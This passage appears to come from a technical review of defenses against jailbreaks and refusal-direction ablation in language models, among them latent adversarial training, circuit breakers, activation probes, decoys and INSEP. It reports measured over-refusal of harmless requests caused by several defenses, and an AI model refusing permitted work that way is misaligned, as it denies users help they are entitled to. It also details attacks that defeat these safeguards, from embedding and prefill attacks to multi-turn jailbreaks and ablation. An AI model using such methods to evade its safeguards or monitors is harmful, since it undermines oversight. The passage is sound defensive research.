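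Uniform refusals might also contribute. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, each example pushes the final activations in nearly the same direction, toward the vector for that word. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that more varied openings went with a less concentrated refusal signal and weaker ablation attacks in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Adversarial training often uses very uniform refusals. For example, Xhonneux and colleagues paired every harmful request with the same sentence. But Labunets did not test LAT, and Abbas and Petrova probably used the same data for LAT and embedding-space training. If so, uniform refusals alone can't explain why the two had different effects.

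Abbas and Petrova found that LAT seemed to make harmful and harmless requests less separable in the four layers they plotted. A company that hosts its model and wants to monitor requests might therefore not benefit from LAT, even though a concentrated signal could help with monitoring.

### LAT in 2026

Researchers now use LAT mostly as a baseline for newer defenses or as a component of them. Some have tried to reduce the compute it requires. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) combines LAT with trained edits to the activations instead of full retraining, and reports that these edits should avoid the very late layers.

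Recent tests confirm that LAT protects well against common text attacks, but they show a side effect that Sheshadri and colleagues had hardly seen. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of jailbreak on three models, scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 100, and measured over-refusal on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harm score, original | Harm score, LAT | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, LAT |
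|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.93 | 5.05 | 7.4% | 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.72 | 6.70 | 1.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.27 | 5.82 | 4.6% | 28.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but those requests resembled the harmful ones only in style. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are closer to the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses. If the adversarial search allows large perturbations, it moves harmful requests toward the same region, and a model that learns to refuse there will also refuse some legitimate questions.

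The size of this effect depends on the implementation. The same team tested LAT again later in the year for *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Over-refusal was again 38.4% on Llama 3, but on Mistral it dropped from 32.3% to 4.7%. Harm scores on Mistral were also several points higher for some of the same attacks. Both tests used the same over-refusal benchmark, so much of the difference probably comes from the training setup.

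Their main criticism of LAT is that if the search always pushes toward the same kind of harmful answer, the model learns to resist only that kind. Their best evidence is requests disguised as code. On Llama 3, LAT lowered the harm score for these only from 22.3 to 19.2, while it lowered the score for GCG attacks from 29.8 to 4.5. ReFAT and DeepRefusal scored about the same as LAT against code, at 18.7 and 19.1, so the failure affects both methods that search for a perturbation and methods that specify a direction.

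Chen and colleagues dropped the harmful target and searched for many perturbations at once. Each had to cause a large, consistent change in a later layer, and the changes had to differ from one another. Some of the perturbations made the model answer in another language, play a role or write code. Training against them lowered the score for disguised requests on Llama 3 to 8.3. Variety seems to matter more than number, because in a separate comparison on Qwen2.5, 64 perturbations chosen for their variety protected the model as well as all 512 did. Both sets worked better than a single targeted perturbation.

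All these attacks were text-based. Neither of the two 2026 papers tested removing the refusal direction from a LAT-trained model, though Brugere and colleagues included LAT in their November 2026 comparison of defenses against this removal.

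## Circuit breakers: diverting the activations behind harmful output

ReFAT and LAT train a model to keep refusing under attack. Circuit breakers are meant for cases where refusal fails anyway. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that when they begin to write a harmful answer, their activations move away from those needed to continue it. The answer then usually turns into nonsense.

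Circuit breakers act on the activations that produce harmful text, not on those that trigger refusal. Ablating the refusal direction should therefore help an attacker little, because the model would start to comply and then become incoherent.

Zou and colleagues expected the defense to work even against attacks that nobody had invented yet. Many different prompts can make a model write a phishing email, but Zou and colleagues argue that the activations behind the email don't depend on which prompt was used. If they are right, a developer can build the defense from a good sample of harmful outputs, without any examples of attacks. Their explanation is also partial, since it assumes only that harmful text always comes from activations of a recognizable kind and leaves open how those activations produce the text.

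The "circuit" in "circuit breakers" is a metaphor from electrical wiring. Zou and colleagues use examples of harmful text to define what the training should break. They don't identify a circuit in the interpretability sense, like the one researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small, and they note that earlier attempts to remove harmful circuits had proved insufficient.

### Harmful answers without their requests

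The main version of the method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. For the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then discarded any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions from XSTest that sound dangerous.

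Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests. When it reads one, its activations largely reflect a coming refusal, even if a harmful answer follows in the training text. Rerouting those activations could damage refusal, and it would miss the activations behind harmful output, which arise only after an attack has got past refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept the harmful answers, because an answer by itself produces the activations of a model that is already complying. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve refusal during training.

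Adding text that gets past refusal to the circuit-breaker set lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.0 to 7.7 out of 10.

### The rerouting loss

During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model being changed. Let $\mathbf{x}_{\text{orig}}$ be the original model's activation for some token and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}$ the new model's activation for the same token at the same layer. On the circuit-breaker set, the loss is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero by the function ReLU:

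$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}_{\text{orig}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}\|}\right)$$

On the retain set, the loss is the distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|\mathbf{x}_{\text{orig}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}\|_2$$

Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). A new activation of (3, 3) points in almost the same direction, so the rerouting loss is 0.99. At (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the original, the loss is 0. It is also 0 at (−3, −4), which points in the opposite direction, because the ReLU sets the negative cosine similarity to 0. On retained text, even the small move from (3, 4) to (3, 3) gives a loss of 1.

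The rerouting loss only penalizes the new activation for pointing in a similar direction to the original one. It doesn't specify what the model should reply instead, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to the original. Most of those directions probably don't encode anything the later layers can use, which would explain the gibberish. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing activations toward random vectors. On Llama 3, two versions of this failed to converge, and a third left the average attack success rate at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. They suggest sending the activations toward a refusal direction instead, but they did not test this.

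The weights on the two losses change as training proceeds. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150, so the rerouting loss starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Ignoring the retain loss at first does little harm, because the new model begins as a copy of the original and its activations on ordinary text haven't changed yet.

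Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only LoRA adapters in the layers up to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU because it didn't require searching for attacks.

### The original results

The table gives some of the 2024 results for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench. The average covers nine attacks and the no-attack condition. The activation attack adds a refusal-related vector to the activations in ten layers.

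| Llama 3 8B | Original | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefill | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation attack | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation score (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning | 68.8 | 68.3 |

On Mistral 7B, rerouting cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2, an adversarial training method built on GCG. R2D2 did better against GCG itself, at 7.8% compared with 11.2%, but much worse against attacks it had not been trained on. Rerouting also worked on a model that reads images and on one that calls software functions.

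The activation attack is the most relevant here. Rerouting cut its success rate from 91.2% to 8.7% without any training to protect the refusal signal. This is expected from the design, since a model that has lost its refusal would still have to write the harmful answer. Prefill attacks, which also skip the decision to refuse, failed even more often. The activation, prefill and embedding attacks together account for more than two thirds of the fall in the average success rate.

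Over-refusal rose somewhat, with Llama 3 failing to answer 6.2% of 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, up from 2.2%. A broken reply contains no stock apology, so Zou and colleagues also counted a reply as a failure if a language model assigned it unusually low probability.

Another experiment had already cast doubt on the premise that all harmful text comes from one easily recognized kind of activation. Zou and colleagues divided the circuit-breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each defense worked well in its own category, but its protection against other harms depended on how similar the categories were. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected less against other harms than training on a broad one. If the premise were true, a sample from any category should have worked about equally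 well.

### Reading activations without changing them

Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with harmfulness probes, a simpler use of the same data. These small classifiers read the model's activations without changing them. They trained one linear probe and one small neural network to distinguish the circuit-breaker set from the retain set. If the probe flagged any token while the model was writing, the software stopped the reply and substituted a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probes and rerouting blocked about the same share of harmless requests.

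| Average attack success, five conditions | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

The neural-network probe achieved 87% of rerouting's reduction on Llama and 96% on Mistral. It did slightly better than rerouting against embedding attacks on Mistral. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from harmful replies being easy to recognize in the activations, at least under these attacks, and less from how rerouting changes those activations.

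The comparison favors the probes, however, because the embedding and GCG attacks optimized their inputs against the model, which includes the rerouting. The probes sat outside the model, and as Zou and colleagues point out, the attacks made no attempt to avoid them. Anyone who downloads an open model can also leave out the probe, whereas the rerouting is in the weights.

Companies that host their models don't have that problem, and probes have worked well for them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected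 model would give. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on similar monitors. Anthropic's testers attacked the complete system and could not inspect its weights or probes, so the result doesn't show that a probe alone would withstand an attacker with white-box access.

### From 9.6% to 100%

Within weeks of the original paper, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) retested its embedding results in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They used the released models and the original evaluation code, but improved the search. Against the rerouted Llama 3, the attack's success rate rose from 9.6% to 51.7%. It reached 100% when they also generated several replies per request and counted any harmful one as a success. Against the rerouted Mistral, the rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2%, and then to 100% with several replies.

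The last figure is more favorable to the attacker than the first because it counts the best of several replies, though a real attacker could also try more than once. The judge doesn't seem to have inflated this figure. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies that the judge had marked as harmful and 20 that it had marked as harmless, and found one mistake in the first group and three in the second.

The first embedding attack was evidently weak even against a model without circuit breakers. In the original table, it succeeded only 80.4% of the time against Llama 3 with no added defense, although a search with no limit on the vectors should almost always succeed, as it did in *Soft Prompt Threats*.

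Success in an unlimited search is weak evidence about mechanism. Schwinn and Geisler's version also reached 100% success against three models without circuit breakers, and they stress that the weakness isn't specific to this defense. Their result does refute Zou and colleagues' stronger description of the method as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, since the rerouted models could still produce them.

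Defenders can reasonably reply that an attack that feeds arbitrary vectors into the first layer doesn't threaten the provider of a hosted model, because users can send only text. Zou and colleagues had already called this threat model unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it matters mostly for open models. On this view, a company could add circuit breakers to a hosted model and disregard the attack's 100% success rate.

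A later test undercut that reply. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses they tested. Against circuit breakers, a text-only attack succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried. They checked successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely fooled the judge. Anyone can send text to a hosted model, so limits on what users can send no longer explain why the defense would hold.

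The text result only partly shows how vulnerable hosted models are. Finding an attack may take many queries and more feedback than a provider chooses to give, and the provider can also add monitors. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. Circuit breakers may have increased the effort a jailbreak takes, but a success rate of 100% doesn't measure that increase.

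Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers among defenses that train on existing attacks, and attribute the failure to not searching for new attacks during training. The classification is odd, since the method was designed mainly to avoid depending on particular attacks. But a modified form of the criticism applies, because Zou and colleagues fixed their sample of harmful text before training and did not search for harmful text that the rerouting misses. LAT does include such a search, but over perturbations instead of texts.

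### Do harmful answers share anything inside the model?

Circuit breakers are based on the premise that different kinds of harmful output have something in common inside the model, and that this common element looks much the same however an attacker elicits the output.

The first claim now has good support. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for individual weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which would be roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks, while scores on general tests mostly held up. Removing random weights of similar size had no comparable effect. Weights identified from malware answers alone also mattered for hate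 speech and instructions for physical harm.

These weights are largely separate from the ones behind refusal. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful answers and also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, as a model with circuit breakers does. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. So targeting the production of harmful text, as Zou and colleagues proposed, is a sensible alternative to strengthening refusal.

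Orgad and colleagues showed that the weights are necessary for much of this behavior, but not that they make up the whole mechanism, and a model left with only those weights collapses. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which limits the edit's use as a defense. The edited models also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

Researchers disagree about where in the model harmful output arises. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) traces it mainly to MLPs in the late layers and a small number of neurons, whereas Orgad and colleagues found it spread more widely across layers than refusal. If the late layers matter most, they may be able to restore the harmful output after rerouting at layers 10 and 20 of 32, but nobody has linked the failures of circuit breakers to this choice of layers.

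However, two harmful answers can depend on the same small set of weights while their activations point in quite different directions, because the same weights process every activation that reaches them. Rerouting works only if the harmful activations can be recognized, and the evidence about activations is less favorable to the premise.

### The same words after a different conversation

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested the rerouted Llama 3 in multi-turn conversations. Averaged over ten harmful goals, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original model. Rerouting therefore reduced the success rate by less than a sixth, whereas it had reduced the average for single-prompt attacks by nine tenths.

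To see why, the team trained a classifier on the rerouted model's activations for the circuit-breaker and retain sets. It was right on 99.9% of held-out examples, which were single exchanges. They applied it to the harmful final answers from five successful conversations. As they included more of the preceding conversation, the classifier generally labeled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and with the full conversation included, it labeled most of them harmless. When they put the same answer after a direct harmful request instead, the share labeled harmful rose again.

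The words of the answer were identical in both cases, so the activations behind a harmful text depend on what came before it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that these activations are independent of the attack. It may also help explain why removing the requests from the training data was not enough, since the circuit-breaker set contained harmful answers with no context, while the attacks surrounded such answers with harmless context.

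Five conversations are a small sample, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that their classifier may respond to some difference between these conversations and its training examples other than harmfulness. Zou and colleagues had also limited their claims to single-turn conversations. A classifier trained partly on long conversations might have recognized the answers as harmful. Harmful activations would then still be recognizable, but more varied than the first sample suggested.

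Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that many different activation patterns can produce the same harmful behavior, although avoiding the usual patterns made a model worse at a complex programming task. If there are too many patterns to sample, a developer could divert the common ones and still leave an attacker many others. The drop in performance could matter in practice, because the most dangerous requests tend to be difficult, and an attack that halves the quality of a difficult answer may leave little of use.

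Rerouting has held up better against attackers who make the same edit for every request. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that rerouting resisted every fixed intervention they tested on models trained to hide a capability, even though the capability was still there. This fits the original result for the activation attack, which was also a fixed edit. The attacks that succeeded against circuit breakers could adjust the input until something worked.

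### What failed

The clearest failure was in the first evaluation. The 9.6% figure for embedding attacks reflected a weak search, and the 3.8% average covered only a particular list of attacks. Those figures may be accurate for that list, but they could not support a claim about unforeseen attacks, because none of the attacks had been designed with circuit breakers in mind.

The text attacks of 2025 revealed another failure, because they produced harmful answers. No prompt could have done this if harmful output always required recognizable activations and training had diverted all of them. At least one of those conditions must be false, but we can't tell which from the attacks' success rates.

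The implementation probably explains some of these failures. Zou and colleagues used short synthetic examples, two layers and 150 training steps. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), which proposes a successor to the method, reports that retrained circuit breakers outperformed the public model in some settings. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) also retrained them on six model families and varied the strength of the rerouting. Better settings might close some gaps, but a higher score against fixed attacks would be open to the same objection as the original score.

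Researchers could test whether harmful outputs share a recognizable pattern of activations, as circuit breakers assume. They would record the activations while a rerouted model writes harmful text under a successful attack, then train a new detector on them. If that detector also recognized harmful text produced by later, different attacks, the shared pattern would exist and the original training would have missed it. If each new attack produced activations that earlier detectors could not recognize, training on more examples would not fix the defense.

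The evidence so far favors a weak form of the premise over the strong one. Different kinds of harmful answer seem to rely on some of the same weights, and ordinary jailbreaks produce recognizable activations. That was enough to build a defense that stopped most of the attacks people were using in 2024. To meet the standard for defense, however, the training must divert activations on every route to a harmful answer that an attacker could practically use, and the multi-turn conversations are direct evidence that it misses some of them.

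## Defenses that hide or spread the refusal signal

An attacker must find the refusal direction before ablating it, usually by subtracting average activations. Several defenses for open models interfere with that step. Some hide the signal, so that the model still depends on one direction but the subtraction yields a different one. Others try to spread the signal, so that no single direction controls whether the model refuses. Hiding the signal works only until someone finds a better way to measure it, and a failed ablation doesn't show whether a defense has hidden the signal or spread it.

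### Defenses against the wrong attack

Much of the work on protecting open models has assumed an attacker who retrains them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether two such defenses, TAR and SEAM, also stop attackers who do no training. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning and teaches the model to keep refusing afterward. SEAM alters the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general ability. Directional ablation and prefilled replies, both well-known attacks that take less compute than fine-tuning, raised success rates against the defended models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

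On one benchmark, ablation succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 85% of the time with no added defense, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. TAR's lower rate came from a damaged model, which scored 47.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the original. The scoring also favored the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the ablation and counted the attack on a request as successful if any version worked. However, ten versions chosen using other requests achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96.

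Kuo and colleagues argue that these defenses fail because the harmful knowledge is already in the model, so an attacker only has to switch off refusal. They think robust open models will need training that removes that knowledge.

A proposed first step is abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), named after "abliteration", the informal term for writing directional ablation into a model's weights. At each training step, ART finds the layer whose refusal direction does the most damage when removed. It ablates that direction and, with the direction removed, trains the model to make harmful answers less likely. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning at about 77%. On Gemma 3 1B, it cut the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

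### Longer refusals

ART, like ReFAT, trains against a direction that the attacker can still estimate. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to change the refusal signal itself. They suspected that refusals produce a concentrated signal because they are short and nearly all alike. They had GPT-4o write 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary exchanges.

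The simulated attacker works on the finished model and knows the standard procedure. It computes candidate directions at many layers and prompt tokens, then picks the one that reduces refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the replies coherent. The table shows refusal rates before and after this attack.

| Model | Original | With longer refusals | Coherent replies after the attack, with longer refusals |
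|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% | 96.2% |

Refusal stayed above 90% in all three models, while the original models' refusal rates fell by nearly 80 percentage points. The experiment had no control trained on the same number of short refusals, so it can't show that length made the difference. Results from other models make that plausible, though, since plain refusal training did little against ablation when Yu et al. and Xie et al. tried it on Llama 3 8B.

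The scoring may also overstate how well the method works. A judge model labels each reply safe or unsafe, so a reply that gives only the neutral overview could count as a refusal. A model that opens with this overview might score well even if ablation had removed the refusal that normally follows.

The result may also mean that the refusal signal moved to a later token instead of spreading over more directions. The explicit refusal now comes in the middle of the reply, but the attacker measures activations at the end of the prompt. Measured at the later token, the signal might be as concentrated as before. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite collateral damage as evidence of spreading. Ablation lowered the original Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on a knowledge test by 1.3 points and the retrained version's by 5.2. The larger drop could mean that refusal had become entangled with other abilities, or that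 the attacker had no good direction to choose and settled for a destructive one.

### Random aliases

A developer can also disguise the signal by editing the weights directly. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that they write a random vector wherever they would have written the refusal signal. If $R$ holds the directions to hide, one per row, and $A$ holds a random alias for each, a matrix $W$ becomes

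$$\tilde{W} = W + (A-R)^{\top} R\,W$$

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), its alias is (0.6, −0.8), and the original matrix writes (5, 2). The edited matrix subtracts 5 × (1, 0) and adds 5 × (0.6, −0.8), so it writes (3, −2). Truong then corrects the matrices that take input from the residual stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the refusal direction.

The AMRA method depends on the original weights never becoming public, because anyone who has them can ablate the unprotected model instead of the edited one.

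An alias is still a consistent difference between harmful and harmless requests, so subtracting averages can find it too. If each edited matrix has its own alias, removing one would leave the others, which may explain the protection. Truong recomputed the direction on the edited models before attacking them. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation lowered a refusal score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defense and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The defense made the drop much smaller, but the score still became negative, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

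In Llama 3 8B, the edit did little harm and raised the score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8. If the score is the log-odds that Arditi and colleagues used, 5.7 means that even the unedited model was almost certain to refuse after ablation, whereas their ablation almost ended refusal in the same model. The attack in this test therefore seems to have been weak, so surviving it is little evidence that the defense works.

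### Decoys

*Decoy Direction Optimization* leaves the refusal signal unchanged and adds a stronger decoy signal. It repurposes a few little-used MLP neurons to output a large vector perpendicular to the refusal direction when an activation has a high refusal component. The developer optimizes the decoys by simulating the attack, then builds the edit into the weights.

Suppose harmful requests have an average refusal component of 5, harmless ones have 0, and the decoy adds 50 in a perpendicular direction. The attacker's difference vector is then (5, 50), less than 6 degrees away from the decoy. The paper proves that a strong enough decoy keeps the attacker's direction nearly perpendicular to refusal.

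A decoy would not preserve refusal at the layer where the attacker measured it. If the average harmful activation there is (5, 50), with the refusal component first and the decoy second, ablating that direction leaves (0, 0), which removes both. The protection has to come from layers that add refusal without adding a decoy. If a later layer writes (5, 0), ablating the same direction leaves about (4.95, −0.50), so nearly all of the refusal remains. This fits the paper's advice to place decoys before the layers on which refusal depends.

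The paper assumes an attacker who knows about the defense and has the edited weights, but lacks the original model and does no fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, the decoys cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and the rate stayed below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. An attacker who measured again after each ablation and removed every direction found so far eventually succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best trained defense in the same test. Unoptimized random decoys helped little, leaving the success rate of standard ablation at 72.3%.

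*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) uses one layer to cancel much of the harmful-harmless difference where attackers usually measure it, and the next layer to restore the activations to nearly their original values. The method defends against an automated search that tries many weight edits and keeps those that change ordinary behavior little. It raised the lowest refusal rate this search could reach from 16.25% to 71.75%, averaged over four models. However, the signal is not completely hidden, because the altered activations must still contain enough information for the next layer to reconstruct it.

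### Making the averages overlap

INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, adds no false signal. It trains the model until harmful and harmless activations overlap along the direction that the attacker would estimate. Let $p$ be an activation's component along the difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1. For a set $U$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones, the separability ratio is

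$$d=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p]-\mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p]+\mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average components were 6.4 and 1.4. If each set has a variance of 1, the ratio is 5² / 2 = 12.5, and the two sets hardly overlap. If training moves the averages to 4 and 3.5 and raises each variance to 2, the ratio falls to 0.5² / 4, or about 0.06. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't change the ratio, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

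At each training step, the program draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It recomputes the direction and lowers the ratio at the layer where it is highest. Other loss terms train the model to keep refusing the requests it refused before, to keep answering those it answered before, and to refuse even after a prefilled opening.

A model can still refuse harmful requests when the ratio is low, because it doesn't have to decide by comparing averages. Suppose every harmless request has a component of 0, while half the harmful ones have −3 and half have 3. Both averages are 0, so the ratio is 0, and an attacker who subtracts one average from the other gets 0. A model that refuses whenever the component is far from 0 still makes no mistakes. Refusal might also depend on other directions, layers or tokens.

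Brugere and colleagues measured the overlap between harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3.2 1B. Before training, a random harmful request had a higher component along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about the level of chance. Another direction, which accounts for the activations' variance as well as their averages, still separated the two sets 99.9% of the time. Ablating this direction didn't stop refusal either, giving a harm score of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.395 in the undefended model. The direction already separated the requests at the first layer, so it probably reflects their subject matter rather than whether the model will refuse.

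This result casts doubt on Abu Shairah and colleagues' explanation of why their own method works. They attribute its success to the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, which ablation shrank by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 13% after training on longer refusals. INSEP cut the squared distance in Llama 3.2 1B by a factor of 100 before any attack, and the model still refused. Refusal therefore doesn't require a large distance between the averages, although such a distance may accompany robust refusal.

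### Seven defenses, five attacks, eight models

Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of defenses against ablation so far. They used eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and tested INSEP, ART, AMRA, ReFAT, LAT, representation rerouting and Booster, a defense against harmful fine-tuning. Four of the five attacks edited the weights: plain ablation, a version of Marshall and colleagues' affine editing, ablation of several directions at once, and an automated search over edits. The fifth prefilled the model's reply. They trained each defense three times and repeated most of the weight edits with three samples of prompts.

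A classifier scored how far each reply complied with a harmful request, from 0 to 1. Ranking defenses by this score alone would put broken models near the top. With LAT, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.003 but refused 87% of harmless requests. With Rerouting, Mistral 7B scored 0.011, but only 62% of its replies were coherent. With AMRA, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question.

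The composite score therefore multiplies safety by usefulness. If $H$ is the average harm score and $K/K_0$ is the share of the original model's knowledge-test accuracy that remains, it is

$$(1-H)\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\big(1,\ K/K_0\big)$$

Directness is the share of replies that try to answer the question. For LAT on Llama 3.2 1B, the three factors are 0.997, 0.13 and 0.66, giving a score of 0.087. INSEP scored 0.833 on the same model. Taking the minimum prevents a good result on one measure from offsetting a very poor result on another.

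The table gives averages over the models. The worst-case column uses the harm score from the most damaging attack on each model instead of the average harm score.

| Defense | Composite | Worst-case composite | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
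| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

INSEP had the highest composite score on every model. Its lead was widest in the worst case, which matters most because a real attacker would choose the most effective attack. Its weakest result was on Mistral 7B, where harm scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 across the attacks.

The comparison favors INSEP, partly because Brugere and colleagues were testing their own method and ran the rival defenses at default settings. When they tried 100 settings per method on Qwen2.5 7B, rerouting improved from 0.459 to 0.763, still below INSEP's 0.864 at its defaults. INSEP is also the only method with an explicit loss term for prefilled replies, although ART trains on harmful openings too. This explains little of INSEP's lead, because INSEP still averages 0.789 when the score excludes the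 prefill attack, and the next best defense averages 0.540.

The attackers' prompts also largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts. A check on Llama 3.2 1B with unrelated prompts gave a harm score of only 0.033, so the overlap may not matter much. The attackers re-estimated the direction on each defended model, but unlike Wollschläger and colleagues, none of them used gradient descent to find a better one.

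Plain ablation was a poor test of defenses on some models because it was weak even against the undefended versions. Without any defense, it produced a harm score of only 0.097 on Phi-4 and 0.121 on Gemma 2 2B, while the automated search produced about 0.84 on both.

Fine-tuning defeated every defense that Brugere and colleagues tried it on. After 100 steps of harmful training, Llama 3.2 1B with INSEP had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. This result agrees with Kuo and colleagues' argument, since INSEP changes access to the harmful knowledge without removing it.

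### Why ReFAT looks so much worse here

ReFAT scored below the undefended version of five of the eight models, although Yu and colleagues had reported large gains. In the table of published results, percentages are attack success rates and decimals are harm scores, so only the direction and rough size of each change are comparable.

| Test | Model | Undefended | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, ablation | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 10.4% |
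| *Decoy Direction Optimization*, ablation | Llama 3 8B | 85.1% | 4.4% |
| *Decoy Direction Optimization*, automated search | Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 85.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, ablation | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| *Decoy Direction Optimization*, ablation | Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 57.6% |
| Brugere and colleagues, ablation | Mistral 7B | 0.720 | 0.588 |
| Brugere and colleagues, ablation | Phi-4 | 0.097 | 0.819 |

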